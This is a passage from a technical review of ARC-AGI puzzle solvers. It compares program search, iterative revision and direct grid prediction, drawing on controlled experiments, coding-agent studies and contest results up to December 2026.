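Revising a program should beat starting again when the first attempt is nearly right. If each fresh program has a 1% chance of being right, a solver limited to 100 programs has a 63% chance of success when it writes them all from scratch. If it instead writes 50 from scratch and uses the other 50 to revise the most promising one, and each revision has a 5% chance of being right, that chance rises to 95%. But if the most promising program is based on the wrong idea and each revision has only a 0.1% chance, the chance of success falls to 42%.

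The low-cost study by Moghe and Chin measured this more directly than the commercial results can. They used the same model throughout, DeepSeek V3.2, with its built-in reasoning mode turned off and no ARC-specific training. In the first stage of their main pipeline, five copies of the model, called explorers, each analyse the demonstrations and summarise the patterns in English. In the second stage, five more copies, called definers, each receive all the summaries and write a Python program. If a program reproduces at least half of the demonstrations but not all, its definer can revise it once.

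In an extended version, a definer can keep revising its programs and, when they fail, start two new explorers. It gives them a list of the ideas that didn't work so that they try different ones.

| Method | Attempts per task | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call that returns only a grid | 1 | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One call with written reasoning first | 1 | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Explorers and definers | 2 | 57.5% | $0.25 |
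| Extended version | 2 | 67.25% | $0.62 |

The single revision raised the share of tasks solved from 56.75% to only 57.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of explorers mattered much more. The pipeline never solved more than 45.5% of tasks with one explorer, but reached 52.75% with two. Removing the scratchpad where the definers reasoned before writing code lowered the share solved by 5.75 points.

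Moghe and Chin argue that definers often start from the wrong idea. When feedback shows that a program fails, a definer in the basic pipeline can only edit that program, whereas one in the extended version can also send out new explorers and start over. The extended version solved 45 tasks that the basic one didn't, and on 31 of them the successful definer had used new explorers.

The average share of correct programs rose 9.8 points, from 46.4% to 56.2%, and the share of tasks solved rose by almost exactly the same amount. In both versions, the two submitted answers achieved about 95% of what a perfect choice among the five programs would have, so better selection doesn't explain the gain.

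The comparison with the single calls is harder to interpret, because the basic pipeline cost about 60 times as much as one call with written reasoning, and the study doesn't test 60 such calls followed by a vote. The comparison between the basic and extended versions is more reliable, although the extended version cost two and a half times as much. Additional definers had almost stopped helping in the basic version, so adding more wouldn't have closed the gap, though more explorers might have.

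Models that perform about equally in a single call can differ widely in the loop. On a subset of 99 tasks, Qwen3-235B solved 17% and DeepSeek 15% when each guessed the grid in one call. In the extended version of the loop, with three definers, Qwen solved 55% and DeepSeek 70%.

Land reached a similar view of revision while building a solver for ARC-AGI-2. Repeated refinement made the candidates more alike and lowered the score. Land's solver therefore uses three commercial models to generate up to 29 candidates, none of which builds on another. Eleven come from programs, some of which go through rounds of debugging. The other 18 are direct predictions from text or images of the grids.

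The solver scored 94.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 72.9% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, where it cost $38.99 per task. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* compared seven systems across the two sets, and this relative drop of 23% was the smallest among them.

Feedback seems to help the solver fix bugs in a program whose idea is right and recognise when to look for another idea. Asking a model to keep improving a program that rests on the wrong idea wastes samples.

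### Coding agents on a fixed budget

None of the commercial harnesses could have entered the Kaggle contest, where solvers run without internet access on four graphics processors for at most twelve hours. One run has to cover all 240 hidden tasks, which have about 340 test inputs. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) calculates that within these limits Qwen3.8-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, can write about 62,000 tokens per test input, enough for one long attempt but not two. If a program takes 300 tokens, that is about 200 programs with no reasoning, far fewer than Greenblatt's 8,000.

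Frieder's team fitted a much larger model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, onto the same contest's hardware. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, its 176 billion parameters would take up 352 gigabytes, but the four processors have a total of 96 gigabytes of memory. The model consists partly of many smaller networks called experts. The team removed some of these and stored the remaining experts at three bits per parameter, then trained the compressed model to imitate the original. A small extra model speeds up text generation by predicting the next few tokens for the large model to check.

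Several agents work on each ARC-AGI-2 task in separate workspaces, where each writes and tests its own programs. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the proposed outputs. This order fits the evidence on revision, since the agents explore the task separately before the refiner combines their work. Because the refiner revises the outputs, a final answer may not be exactly what any program produced.

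The system records everything its agents write, and the team used such records for further training, much as SOAR does. One of its selected ARC-AGI-2 entries uses weights from reinforcement learning. The best entry's public score of 87.22 is not far below the contest winner's private score.

Frieder concludes that no single component accounts for the result, which came from many choices in designing, training and running the model. The result is a strong demonstration that agents can solve ARC-AGI-2 by writing programs on modest hardware, but it is weak evidence about program search itself, because the compression, the training and the refiner all contributed.

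### Programs that fit the wrong rule

Programs that fit the demonstrations by accident are more likely in Python than in a small DSL, because a Python program can refer to particular cells or treat one demonstration as a special case.

On the mirror task, the feedback on `row + row` was that the top row should end in 2, 1 instead of 1, 2. Reversing the row fixes the error, but so do other changes:

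| Revised expression | Demonstrations | Top row of the test output |
|---|---|---|
| `row + row[::-1]` | Both match | 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 1 |
| `row + [row[1], row[0]]` | Both match | 1, 2, 3, 2, 1 |
| `row + [row[-1]] + row[:-1]` | Both match | 1, 2, 3, 3, 1, 2 |

The middle program adds the first two cells in swapped order. This is an obvious repair if all the visible rows have two cells, but it fails on a row with three. More feedback can't help, because the program makes no errors on the visible rows.

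Moghe and Chin saw definers produce this kind of patch, an arithmetic trick that worked on the demonstrations and failed on the test. In the extended version, 65.8% of the definers' runs ended with a program that reproduced every demonstration, but only 56.2% of programs were right on the test, so at least one in seven of the programs that fit the demonstrations was wrong. For Bober-Irizar and Banerjee's DSL search on the evaluation tasks, 22% of the programs that fit were wrong, from a much smaller sample.

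Voting helps if wrong programs produce different outputs from one another. If 40 of 100 programs that fit the demonstrations mirror the row and the other 60 make a variety of mistakes, mirroring still gets the most votes. But samples from the same model tend to share mistakes. In one of Moghe and Chin's tasks, an arithmetic rule and a geometric rule both fit the demonstrations, and the geometric one was right. All five definers in the basic pipeline chose the arithmetic rule. In the extended version, four chose it again, and the fifth found the geometric rule after sending out new explorers.

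The solver still got that task right because it ranks programs by how many demonstrations they reproduce, rather than by vote, and then merges those that give the same test output. The four arithmetic programs therefore used only one of the two attempts, which left the other for the geometric rule. With three or more plausible answers, the solver needs another way to choose among them.

Land makes that choice with three calls to GPT-5.2, which act as judges. Each gets the reasoning and code behind every candidate and picks the two best answers. On one task, 12 candidates produced the same wrong output, 8 produced another, and only one candidate was right. The judges found that nearly all the candidates stamped a pattern at marked places but differed in how they handled a pattern that ran over the edge of the grid. The demonstrations didn't settle this, so the judges used one attempt for each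 possibility and got the task right.

At least one candidate was right for 144 of the 167 public test inputs (86%), but the solver got only 128 (77%). The judges chose the right answer for seven more inputs than a majority vote would have, but missed 17 for which a right answer was among the candidates. Selection was a bigger problem here than in Moghe and Chin's study, perhaps because the examples in ARC-AGI-2 tasks more often fit more than one rule.

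In several of the cases the judges missed, the test input contained something that was absent from the demonstrations. In one task, water flows downwards in the demonstrations, and the test adds walls that block it. Most candidates ignored the walls, and the judges rejected the few that handled them correctly.

Even when all the candidates agree, they can be wrong. To save money, Land's solver stops early if the first eight candidates mostly agree. It did so on 37 inputs and was right on 36. The exception was a task with a key that shows which colour each symbol stands for. In the test, the key had to be read the other way round, but every candidate read it as in the demonstrations. Land considers the demonstrations ambiguous on this point and doubts that any number of further candidates would have helped.

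## Controlled comparisons of program search and direct prediction

Solvers like Land's combine programs with direct predictions, and solvers that use only one of the two usually also differ in their models and training data. A few experiments come closer to changing only whether the solver writes a program or predicts the output directly.

### Two copies of one network

Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same network on the same tasks, one to write programs and the other to write output grids. They began with their own Python solutions to 100 ARC training tasks. Each solution came with a description in English and a second program that generates input grids for that task, because a grid that suits one rule, such as finding a path through a maze, usually doesn't suit another. A language model then recombined these into 100,000 new tasks with known solutions.

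Both networks started as Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Training adjusted each one to make a different quantity as small as possible:

```
program writer      −log P( program | demonstrations, test input )
direct predictor    −log P( test output | demonstrations, test input )
```

*P* is the probability that the network gives to the correct program or the correct grid, so each quantity shrinks as that probability rises.

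The test used the 400 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts each. The program writer produced 2,048 programs per task, and the direct predictor wrote out a grid cell by cell while keeping track of the 20 most probable versions. Li and colleagues ran the experiment with two sets of synthetic tasks, which differed in the model that wrote the English descriptions:

| Descriptions written by | Program writer | Direct predictor | Both combined |
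|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.07% | 13.50% | 19.50% |
| GPT-4 | 18.78% | 15.25% | 26.50% |

The combined score limits how many tasks both networks can have solved. In the top row, the separate scores add up to 24.57%, 5.07 points more than the combined score, so the networks shared at most about 20 solved tasks out of 400. The program writer solved about 44 tasks and the direct predictor about 54, so most of the tasks each network solved were ones the other didn't.

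Two networks might also solve different tasks by luck. To check this, Li and colleagues trained many copies of each kind from different random starting points. Copies of the same kind tended to solve the same tasks, but knowing which tasks a program writer solved was little help in predicting which ones a direct predictor would solve. Some tasks therefore suit programs better than direct prediction, and vice versa. With unlimited training data, either network could in theory learn any rule and the difference should disappear, so it reflects the limits of realistic training.

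Better descriptions raised the program writer's score by 70% and the direct predictor's by 13%, which reversed their ranking. Giving both networks the same data is therefore not enough to make a comparison neutral, because the choice of data can decide which network scores higher.

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on ConceptARC, the set of simpler puzzles grouped by concept. Programs did better on counting, while direct prediction did better on judgements that people make at a glance but would struggle to define in code, such as whether a shape is more horizontal or more vertical. Direct prediction also did relatively well on ConceptARC as a whole. Li and colleagues suggest this is because each puzzle involves only one concept, so the program writer's ability to combine concepts doesn't help. That is plausible, but it rests on comparing two sets of tasks that also differ in other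 ways.

With 200,000 synthetic tasks and 10,000 programs per test task, the program writer scored 30.50% and the direct predictor 19.25%. Test-time training, which only the direct predictor can use in this set-up, raised its score to 29.75%. The two together scored 43.25%, which is 17 percentage points less than the sum of their separate scores. Both methods may therefore have solved the same tasks for up to 17 points, more than half of either score, so the clear separation in the smaller experiment might not hold as the networks improve.

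The largest version reached 56.75%, but its direct predictor had trained on 100,000 examples that the program-writing model never received, so the comparison between the two was no longer controlled.

Program writing also depends more on the compute budget than direct prediction does. To fit the Kaggle contest's limits, Li and colleagues cut the number of programs to a few hundred per task and dropped test-time training. On the private tasks, the program writer then scored 4%, the direct predictor 18%, and the two together 19%. With a larger budget, Akyürek and colleagues scored 53.0% on the public evaluation tasks using direct prediction with test-time training, and 61.9% when they added Li and colleagues' program writer.

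### Seven new combinations

The ARC evaluation tasks had been online since 2019, so Llama may have been trained on some of them before Li and colleagues trained it further. Ouellette avoided this problem in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* by generating all the tasks and, with one exception, training the competing networks from scratch.

The training set had 14 kinds of task built from six operations: flipping a grid left to right, flipping it top to bottom, turning its coloured cells green, and shifting it one cell right, up or down. Six of the tasks used one operation and eight used two. The test set had seven tasks that combined the same operations in ways the training set didn't.

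GridCoder 2, Ouellette's program-search system, works in a language of 34 low-level primitives. Even recolouring takes four steps:

```
1. equal         mark the black cells
2. switch        list the new colours: black for marked cells, red for the rest
3. del           discard the marks
4. set_pixels    paint the listed colours onto the grid
```

The search uses execution guidance:

1. The solver runs the latest step of the selected program and stores the result.
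2. If the result matches the target grids, the search ends.
3. Otherwise, the network takes in the stored results and the targets and assigns probabilities to possible next steps. The solver ignores any step at 0.01 or below.
4. The solver multiplies the probability of each remaining step by the probabilities of the steps before it. This gives a score for each extended program.
5. All the extended programs go into a single queue, ordered by score.
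6. The solver takes the program with the highest score from the queue and returns to the first step.

A single queue lets the search go back to an option it passed over. Suppose the network gives two possible first steps probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The solver runs the more probable one, and the network then gives two possible second steps a probability of 0.5 each. The resulting two-step programs each score 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the untried first step, at 0.4, moves to the front of the queue.

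GridCoder 2 can partly make up for its cut-off by restarting if it runs out of programs before its time is up. When it restarts, it adds some probability to randomly chosen options for the first step. This solved three more test instances.

Ouellette compared GridCoder 2 with four alternatives. The first used the same network but always took its most probable next step instead of searching. The second was the original GridCoder, which predicts a program without running parts of it. The third, a test-time training system, predicted grids directly. It used the network design and procedure of Omni-ARC, a 2024 contest entry, but with randomly initialised weights. The fourth, the only system not trained from scratch, was an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, in which GPT-4.1 mini repeatedly revises a Python program to increase the share of correct cells.

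Each system had three minutes for each of ten instances of every task, and Ouellette ran the whole test five times. The table gives median success rates:

| Test task | GridCoder | GridCoder 2 | Network without search | Test-time training | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right, turn green | 70% | 100% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Flip left to right, shift right | 90% | 80% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
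| Shift diagonally up and right | 70% | 100% | 10% | 40% | 0% |
| Rotate by 180 degrees | 60% | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Flip left to right, shift right, flip top to bottom | 10% | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turn green, shift diagonally | 0% | 60% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Shift left | 0% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 43% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 14% |

The clearest result is the drop from 80% to 10% when Ouellette removed the search, because the network, the language and the training stayed the same. The program built from the network's first choices usually contained an error, but the network gave the right steps enough probability for the search to find them. GridCoder 2's overall score stayed between 78.4% and 82.8% in the five runs, so luck can't explain the difference.

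GridCoder 2's lead over the first GridCoder is largest on the last three tasks, which take three steps drawn from the six training operations. For example, a shift to the left is a flip, a shift to the right and another flip. The first GridCoder averaged 3% on these tasks and GridCoder 2 averaged 60%. Execution guidance should help most on these tasks, but the two systems also have different languages and networks, so guidance may not explain the whole difference.

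AlphaEvolve's low score is weak evidence about program search with language models in general, because it had a small model and only three minutes, and the systems in the previous section have solved much harder tasks. On the first task, it recoloured the cells immediately but never found the shift.

### How level the comparison was

GridCoder 2 scored 80% and test-time training 10%, but this comparison is not decisive because the two systems learned from different information. GridCoder 2 trained on the correct program for every example, while the direct predictor trained only on grids, though on more of them (800,000 pairs against 200,000). The direct predictor also had to get every cell right itself, whereas GridCoder 2 could rely on primitives such as `set_pixels`, which always execute correctly.

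GridCoder 2's language contained everything needed to solve the test tasks. Ouellette left out a brute-force baseline because such a low-level language allows too many possible programs. But if the six training operations were the primitives, there would be only 6 + 36 + 216 = 258 programs with up to three operations, and a computer could try them all almost instantly. The network contributed knowledge of which low-level steps make up each operation and how to chain them.

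Some of the programs GridCoder 2 found did not implement the intended rule. A correct shift to the right moves every cell and then clears the leftmost column. In one case GridCoder 2 left out the clearing step because that column was already black. Ouellette calls this a more efficient solution, and it did produce the right grids, but it would fail on a grid with colours in that column. GridCoder 2 also found a valid shortcut, flipping a grid in one step where Ouellette's own program took three.

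The direct predictor also lost two advantages that such systems normally have. One was pretraining. The other was a set of flips and rotations that create extra training tasks, some of which turned out to be test tasks in disguise. If both grids of a shift to the right are flipped left to right, the pair shows a shift to the left. Ouellette restored these advantages in a second experiment:

| Pretrained weights | Flips and rotations | Test-time training | Success on the seven tasks |
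|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

With everything restored, direct prediction beat GridCoder 2 by 10 points, so whether program search wins this comparison depends on whether direct prediction may use pretraining. The contest version of Omni-ARC had still more help. Chollet and colleagues report that it was pretrained on several kinds of program-induction task and was used alongside a program-synthesis method.

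Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out knowledge a network already has, and finds no substantial evidence that it teaches new tasks. The flips and rotations support part of this conclusion, because they made shifting left a training task and so raised the score on it from 0% to 90%.

However, flipping or rotating both grids of a training task can produce only two of the seven test tasks, the shift to the left and the flip followed by a shift to the right. On the other five, which include a diagonal shift, a half turn and a recoloured shift, test-time training raised the pretrained network's average from 32% to 86%. Pretraining might have covered those operations too, since code that shifts or flips a table of numbers is common. The experiment doesn't show whether test-time training recovered knowledge of the whole combination or helped the network put familiar parts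 together. A run with pretraining and without the flips would have narrowed this down.

Akyürek and colleagues had found a similar dependence on transformed tasks. On 80 ARC evaluation tasks, test-time training made a small language model about six times as accurate. When they removed the flips, rotations and other transformations, the model solved 55% fewer tasks. They interpret the overall gain as evidence that language models can adapt to new kinds of task. Ouellette objects that the evaluation tasks were public and that the synthetic training tasks may have overlapped with them.

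### Practising with rules that keep changing

A network trained on 14 fixed tasks can do well by memorising them. *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) describes a method called meta-learning for compositionality, which prevents this by changing the rules in every training example.

In their experiment, the network receives instructions in an invented language along with the correct responses, which are rows of coloured circles. The examples might show that "dax" means a green circle, "zup" means a red one, and "dax fep" means three green ones. The network then has to respond to "zup fep" with three red circles. The words change meaning in each training episode, so the network can reduce its errors only by learning to work out each word's meaning from the examples and combine the meanings. Its weights stay fixed during the test.

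Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of problem to 25 people, who answered correctly 80.7% of the time. The network averaged 82.4% when it sampled its answers, and its best version was right every time when it gave its most probable answer. The similarity to people was partly by design, because the training data included typical human mistakes at about the rate people made them. On two established language tests, SCAN and COGS, the method reduced the error rate to below 1%. Those results cover new words and new combinations of words, but not new sentence structures.

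In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) applied the method to grids. In each episode, an object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour each trigger a transformation. For example, objects of a certain shape might rotate, objects of a certain colour might move one cell to the right, and objects with the neighbour might grow to the left. The solver gets twelve examples: two for each trigger alone and two for each pair of triggers. It then has to transform an object with all three triggers.

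The triggers change between episodes, and the three-way combinations in the test never appeared as questions in training. As a check, Mondorf and colleagues ran an easier version in which three examples showed the full combination.

| Solver | Combination shown in the examples | New combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
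| 8-billion-parameter ARC model | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same model with test-time training | Not tested | 78.20% |
| Small network trained with changing rules | 99.92% | 78.26% |

The small network, with 5.7 million parameters, averaged 86.73% on new combinations across four splits of the data into training and test sets. This is a counterexample to the idea that a network must write a program to combine operations it has learned separately.

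The comparison with the other models is less impressive than it looks, because the small network was trained on 82,908 episodes in exactly this format, whereas the general language models had to interpret the format from a prompt. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that an ability to combine new concepts from a prompt also emerges in large language models trained on ordinary text. The general models tested by Mondorf and colleagues showed almost none of this ability on these grids, but those models dated from 2024 and early 2025.

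The small network also relied heavily on the paired examples. When Mondorf and colleagues left only single transformations, its average fell from 86.73% to 21.01%. It could mostly extend a combination of two transformations to three, but seldom build a combination of three from single ones. GridCoder 2 made a similar step beyond pairs on its hardest tasks, since none of its training programs combined more than two of the six operations. Mondorf and colleagues didn't test a program-search system on their tasks, so the two approaches can't be compared directly there.

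The test-time training result complicates Ouellette's conclusion. The ARC model had trained on many grid tasks, so it could probably already apply the individual transformations. But the link between a trigger and a transformation holds only within one episode, so earlier training could not have supplied it. Updating the weights on the twelve examples took the model from almost never applying the links together to doing so in most cases.

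### Certainty about the data and range of tasks

Ouellette and Mondorf and colleagues generated their own data, so they could be sure that the test combinations weren't in the training data of the networks they trained from scratch. Nobody can rule out such overlap for a commercial language model tested on public ARC tasks. The drawback of the generated data is that the tests cover many fewer concepts than real ARC tasks do. Ouellette's seven tasks come from six operations, and Compositional-ARC has five kinds of transformation on 10-by-10 grids with at most two objects.

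Ouellette tested GridCoder 2 on the ARC-AGI-2 training tasks after adding 11 primitives to its language and six kinds of task to its training. The language could still express at most 18 of the 1,000 tasks, largely because it had no way to pick out objects. GridCoder 2 solved 15 of the 18, and the network without search solved 5. Search kept its advantage on these real tasks, but they make up less than 2% of the set.

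Testing on the full variety of ARC tasks generally requires a pretrained model. The experimenter can still control the comparison by using the same model for both program search and direct prediction, but can no longer be sure that the tasks are new to the model.

### One model, with and without programs

*The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026) compared direct prediction with program search on the 120 public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-2. For direct prediction, Gemini 3.5 Flash returned only output grids, twelve for each test input, and the solver submitted the two most common. For program search, the same model wrote programs using a library of 91 functions, which the researchers developed from the training tasks alone. They tried sampling up to 16 programs per task, and also improving a few programs with an evolutionary search.

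Direct prediction of the output grid solved 93 tasks, and the best program method solved 68. The methods that used the library failed on 28 tasks that direct prediction solved, but solved 7 that it didn't. When the researchers also allowed ordinary Python without the library, the 28 fell to 21 and the 7 rose to 9.

For 27 of the 28 tasks, at least one program reproduced every demonstration but gave the wrong answer on the test. Across all 120 tasks, the evolutionary search found a program that fit the demonstrations for 106 but solved no more than 68, so at least 36% of those 106 went unsolved. Better selection would have helped only a little, because with 16 samples per task, a correct program was available for about 72 tasks and the solver already chose it for 61 to 64.

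On ARC-AGI-1, Li and colleagues found that only about 9% of programs that fit the demonstrations were wrong. This is a percentage of programs rather than tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the difference is consistent with Land's finding that more than one rule often fits the demonstrations in ARC-AGI-2.

The grid condition used more model calls, about 17 per task compared with at most 16 for programs, but this doesn't explain its lead. With one answer per test input, or 1.4 calls per task, it scored the equivalent of 63.8 tasks, while program sampling needed about 10 calls per task to reach 66.3. These scores give partial credit for tasks with several test inputs. The gap was larger with a stronger model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 110.2 with eight grids per test input and 73.0 with eight Python programs per task.

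Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about direct prediction. The tasks were public, and a model that had memorised their answers would benefit most when it only had to return a grid. The model also reasoned at length before answering in both conditions. Gemini 3.8 Flash produced about 22,000 tokens per call even when it returned only grids, most of them internal reasoning. During that reasoning it could have proposed a rule, tested it on the demonstrations and replaced it, much as a program search does. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues therefore measured the effect of requiring the final answer to be a program, not the value of searching for a rule.

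That may also explain why program search and direct prediction performed more similarly in Li and colleagues' experiments, where the direct predictor learned to produce the output grid without intermediate reasoning.

Programs had practical advantages over grids. A solver can stop once it has two programs that fit the demonstrations but give different test answers. At the largest sampling budget, this reduced model calls by 38% without lowering the score. Stopping at the first program that fit reduced calls by 73% but solved about ten fewer tasks. The evolutionary search could also improve programs without calling the model again, and it raised the score from 49.2 to 58.4 when it started from two sampled programs. When it started without any programs from the language model, the same search found no program that fit all the demonstrations of any task.

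### Programs that predict a game

In the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3, an agent can instead write a program that predicts what each move will do, then plan by running it without using up real moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tests whether this helps.

He compared four versions of one coding agent on the 25 public games. The simplest had to keep only a written description of how the game works. The next also had to maintain a program that simulates the game. Another was regularly prompted to simplify that program by replacing special cases with general rules. The most elaborate version also had tools for replaying its past moves in the simulation, and was instructed to correct the program until every predicted frame matched the recorded one. All four could run code at any time, so the experiment tested the effect of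 requiring the agent to maintain a program, not the effect of letting it write code.

The score combines the levels completed with the number of moves used, relative to people playing for the first time:

| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With simplification | With simplification and checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
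| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |

Requiring the agent to write a program without any checks lowered its score in three of the four settings. With checks, the agent scored highest in all four, but it used 1.8 to 3.3 times as much computation as the agent with only a description. This fits the pattern in the static puzzles, where a program is useful mainly because a solver can test it. However, the version with checks also had ready-made templates and a fixed program structure, which Rodionov didn't test separately.

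Each agent played each game only once, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance. In one game, the GPT-5.5 agent with checking got stuck and scored 4.76 at the extra-high setting, while the description-only agent scored 90.56 and the agent with simplification scored 100. A score of 95 in that game would have raised the checking agent's average by 3.6 points, more than its lead over the description-only agent. Model and reasoning effort mattered much more than the version of the agent, with the average across the four versions rising from 34 at the weakest setting to 73 at the strongest.

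In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum effort, both agents completed all 183 levels, and the description-only agent used 41% fewer moves than the human baseline. The agent with checking scored slightly higher, 98.77 against 95.97, but used more than three times as much computation. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access, but GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games became public and might have recognised them from the screen alone.

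## Results on hidden test sets, 2020 to 2026

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize published the results of its 2026 contests. Four teams scored above 85%, the Grand Prize target, on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%, and Faisal reports that Tufa Labs came second. The winning score in 2025 was 24.03%.

During a contest, Kaggle's "public leaderboard" reports scores on the semi-private tasks. The name is misleading because only the scores are public. Frieder's system therefore got its leaderboard score of 87.22 on hidden tasks.

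In contest scoring, an entry that gets one of a task's two test inputs right earns half credit for that task, as *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* explains. Chen's score of 91.25% equals 109.5 of the 120 tasks.

### Scores on ARC-AGI-1

Wind's brute-force search won the 2020 contest by solving about 20% of the private tasks. The best score on the private tasks had reached 33% by the start of the 2024 contest, and it rose to 55.5% during that contest. MindsAI got the top score but did not release its code, so first prize went to the ARChitects, who scored 53.5%. Both teams trained networks to output grids directly and used test-time training.

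Berman's program-writing solver took first place among commercial scores that December with 53.6%, and two weeks later a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% at $200 per task, according to Berman's *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again*. A different version of o3 scored 53% in a later test. The most recent scores in the table below come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists model scores up to November 20, 2026.

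| Date | System | What it writes | Public | Semi-private | Private | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Wind | Programs in a DSL | 40% | – | 20% | – |
| 2024 | Greenblatt | Python programs | – | 43% | – | about $400 |
| 2024 | ARChitects | Grids | – | – | 53.5% | – |
| Dec 2024 | Berman | Python programs | – | 53.6% | – | $29 |
| Dec 2024 | o3 preview | Grids, after reasoning | – | 75.7% | – | $200 |
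| 2025 | CompressARC | Grids | 20% | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | Grids | 45% | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Berman | English instructions | – | 79.6% | – | $8.42 |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Grids, after reasoning | – | 98.5% | – | – |

Scores on the set no longer distinguish the best models. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic score exactly 98.5% in ARC Prize's list. Since so many models share this score, they probably all miss the same one or two tasks, perhaps because those tasks are faulty or ambiguous.

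### Scores on ARC-AGI-2

Program writing with small open models did badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes a solver that two people worked on for three months. It extended SOAR, which had solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks. The new solver scored 1.67% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, or two tasks out of 120.

The top three entries in the 2025 contest predicted grids directly. Outside the contest, where solvers could use larger models, Berman's method of evolving English instructions scored 29.4%. At the end of that year, ARC Prize (2025) listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model it had verified, at 37.6%. Poetiq's code-writing harness scored higher, at 54%. Imbue (2026) reports that the best model score rose from 54.2% at the start of 2026 to 84.6% by late February.

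The next table includes an example of a very high score on public tasks from Confluence Labs' solver, which directs commercial models to write code.

| Date | System | What it writes | Public | Semi-private | Private | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Trelis | Python programs | – | 1.67% | – | – |
| 2025 | Tiny Recursive Model | Grids | 7.8% | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Berman | English instructions | – | 29.4% | – | – |
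| Nov 2025 | MindsAI | Grids | – | – | 12.64% | $0.42 at most |
| Nov 2025 | ARChitects | Grids | – | – | 16.53% | $0.42 at most |
| Nov 2025 | NVARC | Grids | – | 27.64% | 24.03% | $0.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Grids, after reasoning | – | 37.6% | – | $2.20 |
| Dec 2025 | Poetiq, with Gemini 3 Pro | Programs | – | 54% | – | $31 |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Grids, after reasoning | – | 84.6% | – | – |
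| By Apr 2026 | Confluence Labs | Programs | 97.9% | – | – | $11.77 |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Grids, after reasoning | – | 95.8% | – | – |
| Dec 2026 | 76-million-parameter model | – | – | 35.69% | – | $0.42 at most |
| Dec 2026 | Frieder | Programs, then revised grids | – | 87.22% | – | $0.42 at most |
| Dec 2026 | Tufa Labs | – | – | – | above 85% | $0.42 at most |
| Dec 2026 | Fields Model | – | – | – | 91.25% | $0.42 at most |

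ARC Prize allows contest systems $50 of compute for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 per task, according to its leaderboard page. This limit doesn't include the cost of training a model beforehand.

The best program-writing score under contest limits in this table rose from 1.67% in 2025 to 87.22% in 2026. Python could express the right rules in both years, but the 2026 system had a much stronger model to write them, agents that tested their own code, and further training on records of such work.

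### The top two systems of 2026

Contest rules required prizewinners to publish their solutions, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, and Faisal reports that all the winning systems are open source and can run offline. But neither Faisal nor EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) describes how Fields Model or Tufa Labs' ARC-AGI-2 system works. Faisal credits the year's overall progress to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", which would fit a solver that writes programs, a network that trains on the demonstrations, or a mixture of the two.

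The top two scores are therefore strong evidence that an offline system can solve most hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, but they aren't evidence for or against program search. Frieder's program-writing agents are better evidence that program search can reach that level.

*Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, by Nguyen Minh Thang and Trinh Thi Phuong, describes another combination that fits the contest limits. Their solver uses the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which reasons at length and then predicts a grid. The model then writes a Python program, which the solver runs on the demonstrations. If the program fits them, it provides a second answer, which is usually reliable. When the model runs out of its token allowance and has to answer immediately, its answer is rarely right. The program supplements direct prediction in this solver, whereas Li and colleagues used direct prediction as the fallback.

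### A search over grids

The ARChitects' 2024 system also relied on a guided search, but it searched through possible output grids instead of programs:

1. Before the contest, the team fine-tuned a language model to write grids as text.
2. For each hidden task, the solver trains the model again on that task's demonstrations.
3. The solver builds output grids one symbol at a time. It multiplies the probabilities of the symbols so far and abandons a partial grid when the product falls below a cut-off.
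4. It transforms the task in several ways, such as by rotating it, and ranks each complete grid by how probable the model makes it across all the versions.

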